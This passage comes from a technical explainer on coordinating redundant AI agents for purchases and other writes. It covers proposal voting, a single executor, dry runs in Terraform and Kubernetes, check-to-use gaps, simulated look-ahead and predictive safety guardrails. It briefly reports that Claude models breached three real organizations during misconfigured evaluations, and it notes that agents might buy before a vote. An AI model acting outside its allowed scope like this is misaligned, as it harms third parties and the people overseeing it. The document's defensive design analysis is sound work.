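CATTS falls in between, because its candidates respond to what has already happened. If three agents voted in that way, agent C would see the flight ticket after the first purchase and have to choose between a hotel and a return flight, so the employee would probably get one of the two. But the delegator would have paid for the flight before anyone compared the full cost of the plans, and agent C, which advised against travelling, would cast the deciding vote on how to finish the trip. This matters much more when the steps are purchases than when they are clicks that the agent can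 reverse.

Whole plans are hard to vote on because they rarely match. Two agents may choose the same flight but different hotels, or the same hotel but different rooms, so every plan ends up with one vote. Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, note that majority voting doesn't work for long reports or for answers with several parts. One alternative is a judge that compares complete attempts, as Behavior Judge does.

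Merging the plans is another option, but it did worse than voting in the CATTS experiments. The model combined eight candidate plans into new ones over two rounds, and the agent then succeeded on 35.2 percent of the WebArena-Lite tasks, compared with 43.2 percent for a plain vote on actions. Choosing the final plan at random gave the same score as having an arbiter choose it, which suggests that merging lowered the score.

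A sensible compromise is to vote on the writes that depend on each other as a single proposal and leave everything else out. For example, the agents should propose the flight and the hotel together, but how each agent found the flight doesn't matter to the vote. This keeps the proposals short enough to match fairly often, and the executor never buys half of a plan that the delegator didn't choose.

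### From an approved proposal to a single write

For the vote to mean anything, the proposals have to state exactly what the executor will do. "Buy the Lenovo we discussed" could lead to several different orders. A usable proposal names a tool and gives all its arguments, for example:

`place_order(shop="ExampleShop", product="LT-1432", quantity=1, max_total_eur=1150, address="office-2", account="purchasing")`

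The delegator should decide before the vote which arguments have to match. Two orders for the same product number, quantity and address are the same purchase, even if the agents give different reasons for it. Orders for the 16 GB and 32 GB versions of a laptop are different purchases, however similar the product names look. Having the agents choose a fixed code such as "office-2" from a list prevents different spellings of the same address from splitting the vote.

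Free text needs different treatment because three agents will hardly ever write the same email, and software that combines their sentences may produce a message that none of them would have sent. The delegator can have the agents vote on the recipient, the attachments and the purpose, then choose one complete draft. The approved proposal must contain that exact draft, because a vote to "tell the finance department" doesn't approve any particular wording.

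Only the executor should hold credentials with write access. If the three vendor agents can all use the company's card, any of them can place an order before the vote, even if it has been told not to. It is safer to give them access that doesn't allow purchases, such as a browser that isn't logged in or a read-only account. The agents may then miss some information, since a shop may show its business prices only to customers who log in. The delegator could have the executor look up those prices and pass them to all the agents.

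ArcticSwarm uses software to enforce review. The agent that coordinates the research doesn't have the tool for submitting an answer until at least two reviewers have confirmed the candidate and the system has created a task to look for alternatives, so it can't skip the review. After a time limit, the software drops these conditions so that the run can finish. That is reasonable for a research answer, but for a payment the safer default is to do nothing and ask the delegator.

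The executor also has to carry out the winning proposal. This is simplest if the executor is an ordinary program that copies the approved arguments into a request. The program can store a fingerprint of the approved proposal (a short code that changes if any part of the text changes) and block the outgoing request if its fingerprint differs. If the shop has no interface for programs, the executor may have to be another agent that clicks through the website. That agent might choose a similar laptop if the approved one is out of stock, so a separate program should compare the product, quantity, address and total on the checkout page with the approved order before it allows the final click.

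An approval should authorize only one write. The software marks the approval as used before sending the order, so a late proposal can't start a second vote and a second purchase. If the price or stock has changed since the vote, the executor should stop and the delegator should ask for new proposals. Afterwards, the delegator can read the order back and compare what the shop recorded with what the agents approved.

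These measures reduce three possible buyers to one, but the executor can still buy twice. If the shop accepts the order but its reply gets lost, the executor doesn't know whether to try again. A vote can't settle this, because it can't show whether the shop accepted the order.

### Three vendors' models and one financial record

A pilot in the financial industry combined the outputs of models from competing vendors by vote and recorded a single result. It dealt with corporate actions, which are events such as stock splits and dividends that a company announces to investors. Banks and other intermediaries often retype these announcements separately, and their versions don't always agree. Chainlink (2024), whose software connects blockchains with outside data, announced the first phase in October 2024 with Swift, Euroclear, UBS and several other financial firms.

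Chainlink's *Establishing a Unified Standard for Asset Servicing* describes the second phase, which involved 24 institutions. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each read the same announcement and filled in the same standard form. The software compared their answers field by field. It accepted a field only when enough models agreed, according to *SIBOS 2025*, a presentation by Chainlink's co-founder (Nazarov, 2025). The software then wrote an unconfirmed record. An authorised institution reviewed and signed it, which changed its status to confirmed. The software passed the record on to other blockchains and the Swift network only after it was confirmed.

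Most public information about the pilot comes from Chainlink, including a statement by Stéphanie Lheureux, a director at Euroclear, describing coordination around standards "as demonstrated in this initiative with Chainlink and major financial institutions". The statement is evidence that Euroclear took part in the pilot, but it does not include information on how accurate the models were.

Chainlink reports that the models reached consensus on every corporate action it analysed, but doesn't say how many there were. The PostTrade 360 article *Costly corporate actions come under scrutiny in Chainlink's initiative* puts the agreement at "nearly 100 per cent". Neither figure measures accuracy, since models can agree on a wrong date. Chainlink claims 100 percent accuracy for the finished records, but credits this to the institutions that checked the data and supplied missing fields.

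Voting field by field could in principle combine one model's record date with another's payment date, the same problem as with the trip. The risk is smaller here because the announcement usually gives one correct value for each field, and the models only have to find it. The reviewer also sees the whole record before signing. Choosing a laptop or planning a trip involves preferences as well as facts, so a delegator can't expect as much agreement from three vendors' agents. A participant from the clearing company DTCC told Chainlink Today that even for the simpler job of copying facts from a document, "we're not yet at a stage where you can set and forget it".

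## Dry runs: Terraform, Kubernetes and the gap before execution

A proposal to order a laptop lists a product, a quantity and an address, but you can't tell from it whether the shop would accept the order. A dry run can help settle such questions, because the executor asks the real service what an action would do and the service reports this without performing the action. A delegator can have the executor dry-run every replica's proposal and then carry out only one.

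People who run servers have long used dry runs, because one wrong setting can take a website offline. Coding agents can run the same server tools from a command line. Terraform and Kubernetes are two of these tools, and their documentation explains in detail what a dry run covers.

### How Terraform saves a plan and applies it

Terraform, made by HashiCorp, sets up servers, databases and networks at cloud providers. The user writes a configuration that describes what should exist, and Terraform works out the changes needed to get there. It records what it has created in a state file.

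Suppose the configuration asks for three servers and two exist.

1. The command `terraform plan` reads the current settings of the two servers and compares them with the configuration. It produces a list of changes, in this case the creation of one server, and changes nothing.
2. With the option `-out`, the command saves the list to a file. Without that option it produces what HashiCorp calls a speculative plan, which is only a description.
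3. A person or a program inspects the saved plan with `terraform show`.
4. The command `terraform apply`, given the file, makes the changes. A HashiCorp tutorial states that it performs only those listed in the plan.

If the user runs `terraform apply` without a saved plan file, Terraform makes a new plan and asks for approval, according to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*. The new plan may differ from the one the delegator looked at earlier. If the user passes a saved plan file, that counts as approval, so Terraform doesn't ask again. It also accepts no further planning options, because the file already contains the final decisions, so an executor that applies the file can't substitute a different plan.

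Terraform numbers the versions of its state file and rejects a saved plan made from an older version, which also protects against duplicates. Suppose three agents share one state file and each saves a plan to create the company's third server. The executor applies the first plan, which updates the state file. If it then tries to apply the second plan by mistake, Terraform rejects it as out of date, and the company still has three servers. A new plan would do no harm either, because the third server already exists and Terraform would report no changes to make.

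This protection depends on the shared state file. If each agent starts with an empty one, Terraform has no record of the existing servers, and the three agents may create a total of nine new ones. The version number also doesn't reflect changes made outside Terraform. If an administrator deletes a server through the provider's website after the plan is saved, the state file stays the same and Terraform still accepts the plan. For runs that skip approval, HashiCorp recommends making sure that the infrastructure can be changed only through Terraform.

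### Three depths of dry run

Some dry runs check much less than Terraform does. Amazon's EC2 service, which rents out virtual machines, has a `DryRun` parameter that checks only whether the caller has permission (Amazon's documentation, *dryRun*). It returns an error either way: `DryRunOperation` if the caller has permission and `UnauthorizedOperation` if not. An agent that treats every error as a failure would mistake `DryRunOperation` for a failed check. The check doesn't show what the machine would cost or whether Amazon has one available.

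According to AWS's *testing permissions*, a parameter with the same name in another Amazon service, which manages encryption keys, also checks whether the request's other parameters are correct. Classmethod's *I Tried Out "DryRun," the New Feature Now Supported by Kinesis* (2026) reports that Kinesis, Amazon's data-streaming service, gained a DryRun parameter only on September 1, 2026. A delegator has to look up whether each service has a dry run and what it covers.

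Kubernetes, which runs programs across a group of computers, goes further. Its API server stores descriptions of what should be running, and users change what runs by editing them. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a dry run goes through every stage of a real request except the last, storage. The server checks the caller's permission, merges the change with the existing object, fills in default values, validates the result and returns the object it would have stored. A few values, such as timestamps and randomly generated identifiers, will probably differ in the real run.

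A Terraform plan covers many objects and lists what will change in each. But Terraform calculates the list itself, and the cloud provider doesn't receive the writes until the executor applies the plan. The provider may then reject a write, for instance because the account has reached its limit on servers, after Terraform has made other changes in the plan.

Kubernetes has the opposite weakness. In a dry run, the real server examines each request, but it handles one object at a time. Suppose a plan creates a namespace (a named area for related programs) and then puts a program in it. The dry run of the second step will normally fail because the dry run of the first step didn't create the namespace.

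| Dry run | What it checks | What it returns | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| EC2 DryRun | The caller's permission | One of two error codes | Price, availability and the effect of the action |
| Kubernetes dry run | Permission, validity and conflicts with the existing object | The object as the server would store it | The effect of earlier steps in the same plan |
| Terraform plan | Differences between the configuration and the current settings | A list of creations, changes and deletions | A rejection by the provider during the write |

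Permissions complicate dry runs on several platforms. Kubernetes requires the same permission for a dry run as for the real request, so an agent that can dry-run a deletion can also delete. If only the executor has write access, the agents should submit proposals for the executor to dry-run. The executor should also do the dry runs on EC2, because a check with an agent's credentials shows only what that agent may do.

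### When the check has side effects

Before the Kubernetes server stores an object, it may call other programs, called admission webhooks, that can change or reject the request. A company might use one to require that every program have a named owner. Some webhooks also act on other systems, for example by adding an entry to an inventory or messaging the operations team. If a webhook sent messages during dry runs, comparing three proposals would give the team three messages about changes that nobody had made.

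For this reason, Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* tells webhook authors to declare their webhooks' side effects. `None` means calling the webhook never has side effects. `NoneOnDryRun` means it may have some, but suppresses them when the request is marked as a dry run. If a dry run would trigger a webhook with neither declaration, the server doesn't call the webhook, and the whole dry run fails. This rule already applied to the beta version that Kubernetes (2019) described.

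A user reported running into this rule in *ECK 1.4.1 dry run is not working*, a post on the forum of the search software company Elastic. The server rejected the dry run because the side effects of Elastic's webhook were listed as "Unknown". Kubernetes' developers also had to check their own components, and *KEP-576*, the design document for dry runs, names several built-in ones that might have side effects, including one that enforces quotas and one that creates missing namespaces.

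The Kubernetes documentation guarantees that dry runs have no side effects, but the server can't verify what a webhook's author declares. If the author declares `None` by mistake, a dry run will still send messages to the operations team. The labels on agents' tools have the same weakness. A delegator can at least copy the Kubernetes default and treat a dry run as a real write until the service's provider states that the dry run has no side effects.

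### Comparing changes instead of plans

Agents from different vendors may describe the same action quite differently. Dry runs make their proposals easier to compare, because the executor can compare the predicted changes instead of the descriptions.

Suppose a company's website runs as two copies of a program on Kubernetes, and the delegator asks three agents to increase the number of copies to four and change nothing else.

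| Agent | Proposal | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| A | One line that sets the number of copies to four | Copies: 2 to 4 |
| B | A complete 60-line description of the program, with four copies | Copies: 2 to 4 |
| C | The same description as B's, but without the line that limits memory | Copies: 2 to 4; memory limit: 1 GB to none |

B and C have nearly identical text, and A differs from both. But the dry runs show that A and B would have the same effect, while C would also remove the memory limit. This is an easy mistake to make, and the Kubernetes documentation warns that a program that replaces a whole object may accidentally drop fields from it.

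The executor gets the predicted change by comparing the object returned by the dry run with the current one, ignoring generated values such as timestamps. It can then count A and B as two votes for the same action even though their wording differs. The comparison also makes omissions visible. A reviewer could easily overlook a missing line in C's proposal, but the predicted change shows that the memory limit will be removed. This helps even if two of the three agents make the same mistake and win the vote.

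All the dry runs have to start from the same state. If someone changes the website after the first dry run, two identical proposals may appear to have different effects. The executor should do the dry runs close together and check that the object's version number was the same each time. With Terraform, the executor also has to ignore the labels that agents choose in their configurations, because two agents may give the same server different names. The tools already provide these features, but the idea that they can be used to compare competing vendors' agents is an inference from how they work.

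### The state can change after the check

A dry run reflects the state of the service when the check runs. If a price rises or another user edits a file before the executor acts, the real action may have a different effect. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault.

Redundancy lengthens the gap because the delegator has to wait for the slowest agent, compare the proposals and perhaps ask a person to approve one. Suppose a price changes at random, once an hour on average. The probability that it changes during a gap of t hours is 1 − e^(−t). This is about 0.3 percent for a single agent that takes ten seconds to act, and about 15 percent for three agents and a human reviewer who together take ten minutes.

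There is little research on this fault in AI agents. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists only two papers on it.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 tasks for tool-calling agents, each requiring at least two tool calls. The tasks came from an existing benchmark with simulated banking, travel, Slack and office environments. The researchers marked a task as vulnerable if one call read something and a later call relied on it staying the same. For example, an agent might find a free slot in a calendar, but a colleague could take it before the agent books it. They found that 56 of the 66 tasks were vulnerable, meaning that a fault could occur, but did not measure how often one would.

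They tested three defences with the model GPT-4o:

- Rewriting the user's instructions to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- Software that watched for risky pairs of tool calls detected 25 percent of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions, but only 14 percent in the plans that the agent made itself.
- Combining two tool calls into one reduced the average gap between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds in the Slack environment.

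With all three defences, the share of runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12 to 8 percent, a difference of about three tasks. The 12 percent is puzzlingly low, because the researchers had marked 55 of the 66 plans as vulnerable. It may count only the cases that the monitoring software detected, and that software missed most cases.

Combining the calls shortened the gap the most, because the model no longer had to read the first result before making the second call. But the model also can't use the first result to decide what to do, so the combined tool needs the decision built in, as in "buy this laptop if the total is at most €1,150". That works for a price limit, but not for a judgement such as whether a supplier's reply sounds trustworthy.

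Browser agents have a longer gap, because the model may spend about ten seconds deciding where to click. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source agents on nine purpose-built web pages and five real websites. On one page, the agent had to buy a ticket if it cost at most $600. The page showed $500, then changed the price to $700 while the agent was deciding. All ten agents failed this test.

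Three of the agents handled changes to the page's layout because they selected a button by its identity in the page's code. Agents that clicked at screen coordinates could click an advertisement that had moved into the button's place. Agent S, from the same project as the Agent S3 used with Behavior Judge, failed all 14 tests.

The researchers then added software that records changes to the page while the model is deciding and blocks the action if anything relevant has changed. They tested it with one agent, running each of the 14 cases ten times. The agent failed at least once in every case without the software, but never acted on outdated information with it. Adding a warning about page changes to the model's instructions made no measurable difference.

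The monitor left a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the last check and the click. It can also stop an agent unnecessarily, since many pages change constantly as they load new advertisements. Because it only watches the page, it can't detect a price that has changed on the shop's server but not yet on the screen.

An attacker can exploit the gap between preview and execution. Many cryptocurrency wallets preview a transaction before the user signs it. Scam Sniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* describes a theft in which a fraudulent website offered a small payment and the wallet's preview showed the user receiving it. The thieves then changed the state that the transaction depended on. About 30 seconds later the user signed, and the transaction emptied the wallet of 143.45 ether, worth about $461,000.

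The press reports of the theft rely on the account of Scam Sniffer, which makes software to protect against such fraud. SC Media's *transaction simulation spoofing attack targets cryptocurrency wallets* repeats the company's figure for the loss. CryptoSlate's *Crypto phishing scams drained $10.25 million in January* cites its total of $471,000 for this type of theft in January 2025, which is consistent with one large theft that month. The victim was a human user, but an agent that relied on the same preview would have had the same problem.

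### Rejecting a write when the check is out of date

Repeating the dry run just before the write shortens the gap but doesn't close it. To close it, the service has to check and write in a single step.

**Version checks.** Every object in Kubernetes has a version number that changes when someone edits the object. The executor can include the number from its dry run in the real request. If the object has changed since then, the server rejects the request with a "409 Conflict" error. According to the documentation, a program that replaces a whole object is responsible for supplying the number. The number is optional for smaller edits, such as agent A's single line, so the executor should add it.

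The check can also stop duplicates. If three replicas read the same version and each sends an update with that version number, only the first succeeds. But the documentation advises programmers to handle conflicts by retrying, and an agent may do the same. Reading the new version and setting the number of copies to four again changes nothing, but if the agent's instruction is to add two copies, the retry leaves the website with six.

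A version check can be too strict, because an edit to an unrelated field also blocks the write. Kubernetes also allows a condition on a single field, such as "set the number of copies to four if it is now two". Neither check covers things outside the object, such as the price of running it. An order for a new laptop has no earlier version to compare against, so it needs a different safeguard against duplicates.

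Jiang and colleagues propose something similar for browsers. The agent would send each click with a condition, such as the button's identity and position, and the browser would perform the click only if the condition still held. Current browsers don't offer this.

**Expiring preview tokens.** Scam Sniffer recommends that wallets refresh a preview before important operations, show when they made it and warn the user when it is old. A warning only works if someone notices it, so a service could instead issue a token with each preview, require that token with the real request and reject it after a set time. Kubernetes already uses expiring tokens for reading long lists in parts. Each token refers to one version of the list and expires after five minutes by default.

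For a purchase, the shop would return a price and a token. When the executor sends the token back with the order, the shop either charges the quoted price or rejects the order. The token has to commit the service to the result it previewed. An expiry time alone isn't enough, since the cryptocurrency theft took about 30 seconds and a five-minute token would still have been valid. The scheme also requires an honest service. Against a dishonest one, the delegator needs a limit that someone else enforces, such as a spending limit set at the bank.

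If a service offers neither version checks nor tokens, the executor can do its last check immediately before it acts. In the example of a price that changes once an hour, shortening the gap between the check and the action from ten minutes to 0.13 seconds reduces the chance of a change from 15 percent to about 0.004 percent. That calculation covers accidental changes, whereas an attacker can choose when to make a change. Jiang and colleagues argue that it is still hard to time a change to fall within such a short gap, because the model's thinking time varies.

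### A draft is not a dry run

Many actions have no real dry run. An online shop comes fairly close to offering one, because its checkout page shows the total, tax and delivery date before the final click. But filling the cart still changes the account and may reserve stock.

Comparing predicted changes wouldn't help to choose between three agents' draft emails to the finance department, because each would have the same immediate effect, a new message in the department's inbox. The drafts don't show what happens after that. The address may forward to forty people, or an automatic rule may open a support ticket. The recipient may take a question about a laptop as permission to order one.

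The executor can check some of this separately, for example by looking up who is on a mailing list if the mail system allows it. A test message to the delegator's own address shows whether the formatting works, but not how the finance department will respond.

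## Simulating an action first: WebDreamer and copied virtual machines

When a service offers no dry run, an agent can still preview an action before performing it on the real service. Researchers have tested two ways to do this. A language model can predict in words what the action would do, or software can copy the agent's computer and perform the action on the copy. In both cases the agent previews several actions and then performs one for real.

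The studies used this arrangement to try to make single agents better at their tasks, but it also suits redundancy because agents from several vendors could propose the candidate actions.

### Why a tree search has to go back

The simplest web agents take whatever action looks best on the current page and continue from the result. An agent that uses tree search tries several paths before choosing one. It follows a path for a few actions, scores the page it reaches, and then backtracks, which means returning to an earlier page to try another path.

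Backtracking is easy on a test website. The software records the actions that led to each page, and returns to a page by resetting the whole site and repeating them. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* that nobody can reset a live site this way. On Amazon alone, an agent can submit an order, open an account or change the privacy settings. If one path of the search ends in an order for a laptop, returning to the product page doesn't cancel it, and the next path may place another order, as replicas might if they ran one after another on the same account.

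*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) keeps the search but limits backtracking. It distinguishes a site's temporary state, such as the scroll position, from its persistent state, such as the data on the server. It treats actions that change persistent state as destructive and puts them off for as long as it can. After performing one, it drops every earlier page from the search and starts a new tree from the current page.

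Destructive actions are hard to recognise in time. Before acting, WebOperator treats most buttons and the Enter key as potentially destructive and links as safe. After acting, it checks the type of request the browser sent, which differs between fetching data and submitting or deleting it. The second check uses better information, but any order has already been placed by then. A link that changes data could get past both checks if it sends an ordinary page request.

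### How WebDreamer previews an action

Gu and colleagues' own system, WebDreamer, doesn't backtrack at all. It relies on the fact that a language model trained on much of the web has a fair idea of what happens after a click on "Checkout". A program that predicts the results of actions is known as a world model. At each step, WebDreamer does the following:

1. A model looks at the current page and proposes several actions. Another call removes the ones that don't seem relevant.
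2. For each remaining action, a language model writes a short description of how the page would change.
3. A language model scores each predicted outcome. It gives 1 if the task would be complete, 0.5 if the agent would be on track and 0 if the action looks wrong. The software repeats the prediction and the scoring several times and takes the average.
4. The software performs the action with the highest average on the real website.
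5. The agent looks at the new page and starts again, until it declares the task finished, reaches a step limit or keeps repeating itself.

In the paper's example, the candidate actions are clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into the search box. WebDreamer clicks "Electronics", which has the highest average score, 0.8.

The table gives success rates with GPT-4o as the model. Agents have improved so much since 2024 that the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

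| Benchmark | No look-ahead (percent) | WebDreamer (percent) | Tree search (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena, 233 tasks on copied websites | 17.6 | 23.6 | 26.2 |
| Online-Mind2Web, 100 tasks on real websites | 26.0 | 37.0 | Not feasible |
| Mind2Web-Live, 104 tasks on real websites | 20.2 | 25.0 | Not feasible |

On the copied websites, WebDreamer completed about 14 more tasks than the plain agent and about six fewer than tree search. (Another table in the paper lists WebDreamer at 23.2 percent, a difference of one task.) The gain on Online-Mind2Web is larger but less certain, because a program graded those tasks and its grades matched those of human graders only 85 percent of the time.

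On the copied shop, tree search took 11.4 real actions and about 13 minutes per task, while WebDreamer took 4.5 actions and three minutes. The plain agent also took 4.5 actions, in about a minute and a half. For a delegator worried about side effects, the number of actions matters more than the time, because on a live shop tree search would have had about two and a half times as many chances to change something.

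Gu and colleagues also tested whether the predictions helped by removing them and having the model score the proposed actions directly. On the shopping tasks, this version did only slightly better than the plain agent and much worse than the full method.

WebDreamer can look further ahead by imagining a second and third action after the first. This lowered its success rate, though it stayed above the plain agent's. To look two steps ahead, the model has to choose an action on a page it has only predicted, and it tends to imagine a useful one whether or not the real page would allow it. After clicking "Office Products", for instance, it might imagine clicking on the right laptop. Every candidate action then seems to lead to success, so the scores no longer separate good candidates from bad ones.

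That is a serious limit for purchases, because the damage may come several steps after the action that causes it. A preview of one step would show that a free trial has started but might not show the charge a month later.

The researchers also trained a smaller world model, which did nearly as well as GPT-4o on the real websites. To collect its training data, a program clicked and typed at random on web pages and recorded 3.1 million changes. The researchers filtered out potentially harmful records afterwards, but this didn't undo any clicks already made on live sites.

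### Copying the machine instead of predicting

*Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether wrong predictions were holding these agents back by replacing the predictions with real outcomes on 360 of the OSWorld desktop tasks. If wrong predictions were the problem, this should help a lot.

At each step, the agent's model proposes three actions. The software takes a snapshot of the virtual machine and loads it into three others. It performs one proposed action in each copy and may let the agent continue there, up to three actions in total. A judge, which is the same model with different instructions, compares the resulting screenshots and picks one of the proposed actions. The software then performs only that action on the main machine and makes fresh copies for the next step. Unlike Behavior Judge, which compares finished attempts,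 this judge chooses at every step.

The screen on a copy differed from the later screen on the main machine in only 0.97 percent of about 238,000 cases. In a sample of around 40 mismatches, most were changes to web pages, such as a different advertisement, and the rest came from programs running at slightly different speeds.

In the main experiment, the agent and the judge also had a tutorial for each task. People had checked 110 tutorials taken from the web, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the other 250 after searching the web. The table shows how many tasks each model completed within 50 steps.

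| Model, with a tutorial | Judge without look-ahead (percent) | One action ahead (percent) | Two actions ahead (percent) | Three actions ahead (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 57.4 | 57.5 | 57.7 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.0 | 70.7 | 70.1 | 72.3 |

Look-ahead never produced a statistically significant improvement, even though the judge evaluated actual outcomes. The tutorial helped much more, raising the success rate of Qwen3-VL-32B with a judge from 47.4 to 57.4 percent.

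Without a tutorial, using the copies to look two actions ahead raised the same model's success rate from 47.4 to 50.6 percent, or from 43.8 to 48.0 percent with a limit of 15 steps. Looking one action ahead made almost no difference. Nguyen and colleagues also adapted WebDreamer's method to desktop tasks, and it scored 47.0 percent looking one step ahead and 47.5 percent looking two ahead. Their baseline already had a judge choosing among three actions, so it was harder to beat than the plain agent in the 2024 study. Still, WebDreamer did not repeat its earlier advantage over scoring the candidate actions directly when tested with this model.

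The main weakness was how the judge assessed outcomes. Nguyen and colleagues used Gemini to sort 2,116 failed runs by cause, after checking that its answers matched their own main diagnosis in 90 percent of a small sample. The most common problem was that the agent or the judge couldn't tell whether the task was complete. The second most common was misjudging how much progress an action had made.

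In one task, the agent had to reopen a closed browser tab. It used the correct keyboard shortcut and should then have declared the task finished, but the judge compared the candidates' outcomes and chose the shortcut again. If the action had been clicking "Place order" for a laptop, the agent would have ordered a second one.

Look-ahead did help where an action's effect was easy to see and the agent had little time to recover from a mistake. In a task from a second benchmark, which uses scientific software, the agent had five steps to travel to Neptune in an astronomy program. The tutorial listed three ways to do this. Without look-ahead, the agent tried the first, which didn't work, and ran out of steps. With look-ahead, it tried all three on copies of the virtual machine, saw that only right-clicking worked, and finished in four steps. A mistaken purchase is even harder to recover from,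 so previewing one might help more than look-ahead did on average, but only if the judge can interpret the preview.

All the models were from the Qwen family, and the judges had no special training for judging. The researchers acknowledge that larger models might make better use of what they are shown. A delegator with three vendors could choose a judge from outside all three, but the study didn't test this.

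### Whether a preview prevents harm

Both studies measured task completion, not harm. An agent that bought the right laptop but also signed the user up for a newsletter would normally get full marks. WebDreamer's higher scores are therefore not evidence that it protects users, and the small gains in the copied-machine study don't show that previews are useless as protection.

As with a vote on proposals, the agent never runs the losing candidates on the real website, provided that the preview itself has no side effects. This holds even if all the predictions are wrong. Simulation might also lead to a less harmful choice, but WebDreamer's scoring isn't designed for that, because it rewards progress towards finishing the task. An action that completes the task and adds an unwanted charge could still score 1.

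Other systems check predicted outcomes for risk and can intervene before a risky action. *SafePred* (2026) does this for agents that operate computers, and *SeerGuard* (2026) does it for agents that operate phones. *SafePred*'s failure analysis found that the check is limited by the model's reasoning and the safety rules it applies. Open models without extra training often classed reasonable exploration as high risk.

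Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of predictions on safety directly in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. In one arrangement, the agent could consult a prediction but was free to ignore it. In another, a prediction of harm blocked the action and sent it back to the agent for revision. The table shows the results on a benchmark of digital workflows, scored from 0 to 100.

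| Model | Safety, no prediction | Safety, optional prediction | Safety, blocking | Task completion, no prediction | Task completion, blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Optional predictions made two of the four models less safe. Blocking made all four safer, but GLM and GPT completed noticeably less work, and the average task used more than six times as much text. The benefit also depended on the setting. In a simulated household, blocking raised the share of tasks Gemini completed with confirmed safety from 20.4 to 33.0 percent, but the other three models did slightly or clearly worse.

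It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the predictions. Zhao and colleagues found that the models missed many risky cases and did worse the further ahead they had to predict. When the researchers corrupted the predictions, some of the safety gains remained. Perhaps having to reconsider an action makes an agent more careful, regardless of the prediction.

They also replaced predictions with outcomes that they had verified in a sandbox, a closed-off test environment, but agents still broke safety rules later in the task. Checking actions one at a time can miss problems in the whole sequence, such as duplicate purchases. An order for one laptop is wrong only if somebody has already ordered it, but if three replicas each rehearse the order in a separate copy, each sees only one laptop arrive. To catch the duplicate, the delegator has to compare the replicas' planned writes or rehearse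 them together in one copy.

### What a copy can't contain

Nguyen and colleagues copied the agent's computer but not the internet, and an agent on a copy could open live web pages. Suppose the three candidate actions are clicking "Place order", pressing Enter on the same button and submitting the form with a keyboard shortcut. Each copy would send an order to the real shop. The judge would then pick the best of the three actions, and the main machine would carry it out, sending a fourth order. The study reports no such duplicate orders, but its design would not prevent them.

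Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations. A rehearsal has no side effects only if its environment is isolated from real systems, and telling an agent that it is in a simulation doesn't provide that isolation.

Closing the environment means cutting the copy off from real services and building imitations of the ones the task needs, as OSWorld 2.0 does with its websites. This is a lot of work for a single purchase. The survey *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) lists online services and users' own environments among those that are hard to replicate in large numbers. Even a careful imitation leaves out facts the delegator would most like to know.

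An imitation shop has the stock and prices that its builder gave it. It can show whether an agent picks the right product and respects a price limit. Like a dry run, it can't show whether another customer will buy the last laptop before the executor acts. Separate copies also hide competition between replicas, because three replicas can each rehearse a successful purchase when the real shop has only one laptop left.

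The imitation bank approves payments according to whatever rules its programmer wrote. A real bank's fraud checks may consider the customer's history, device, location and other recent payments, and the bank has good reason to keep its rules secret, since thieves could also rehearse against them. Redundancy might itself trigger a check, because three vendors' servers using one company card within a minute could look like theft. No single replica's rehearsal would reveal that.

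A language model can simulate a supplier's replies so that the delegator can see how an agent responds to a refusal or a counter-offer. The real supplier's answer depends on information the model doesn't have, such as how many laptops the supplier needs to sell this month. If the simulated supplier always grants a discount, the delegator may choose the agent that bargains hardest and then lose the deal. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* warns that a confidently wrong simulation can be worse than none.

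Email combines several of these problems. A fake mail server accepts messages but delivers them to nobody. Sending a message to it first can confirm that the address is valid, the attachment is complete and the text contains no unfilled placeholders. This test can't show whether the real message would get past the recipient's spam filter or, as with any draft, how the recipient would understand it.

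The fake server does record how many copies of the email the agent sends, though. If the server's outbox holds two after a single run, that agent sends duplicates even when it works alone, and the delegator can find this out before anyone receives a copy.

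## Holding effects back until one run is chosen: MapReduce and Cordon

A delegator can turn a rehearsal into a way of doing the job by keeping the messages that replicas send to a fake mail server, comparing them and sending the best one for real. Engineers call this staging, which means that software records an intended effect and holds it back until someone approves it. The commit is the moment when the effect becomes real.

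Staging resembles a vote on proposals, but the agent doesn't have to stop and describe what it wants to do. For example, it calls the mail tool as usual, and the software around it stores the message instead of sending it. Google used the same idea more than twenty years ago to run several copies of a task and keep one output.

### Backup copies in MapReduce

MapReduce is a library that Google's programmers began using in 2003 to process large amounts of data on many machines at once. *MapReduce* (Dean and Ghemawat, 2004) describes how the library divides a job into thousands of tasks. Map tasks extract data from pieces of the input, such as every word on a web page. Reduce tasks combine the extracted data into final files, such as a list of how often each word occurs. A program called the master assigns the tasks to machines.

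One slow machine can delay the whole job. A faulty disk, for example, may read 1 MB per second instead of 30. When a job is nearly finished, the master therefore starts a backup copy of each remaining task on another machine and counts the task as done when either copy finishes. The backup copies usually increase the computing power used by no more than a few percent.

Two machines may now finish the same reduce task and produce the same output file. MapReduce handles this as follows:

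1. Each copy of the task writes to its own temporary file, which no other task reads.
2. When a copy finishes, it asks the file system to change the temporary file's name to the final name.
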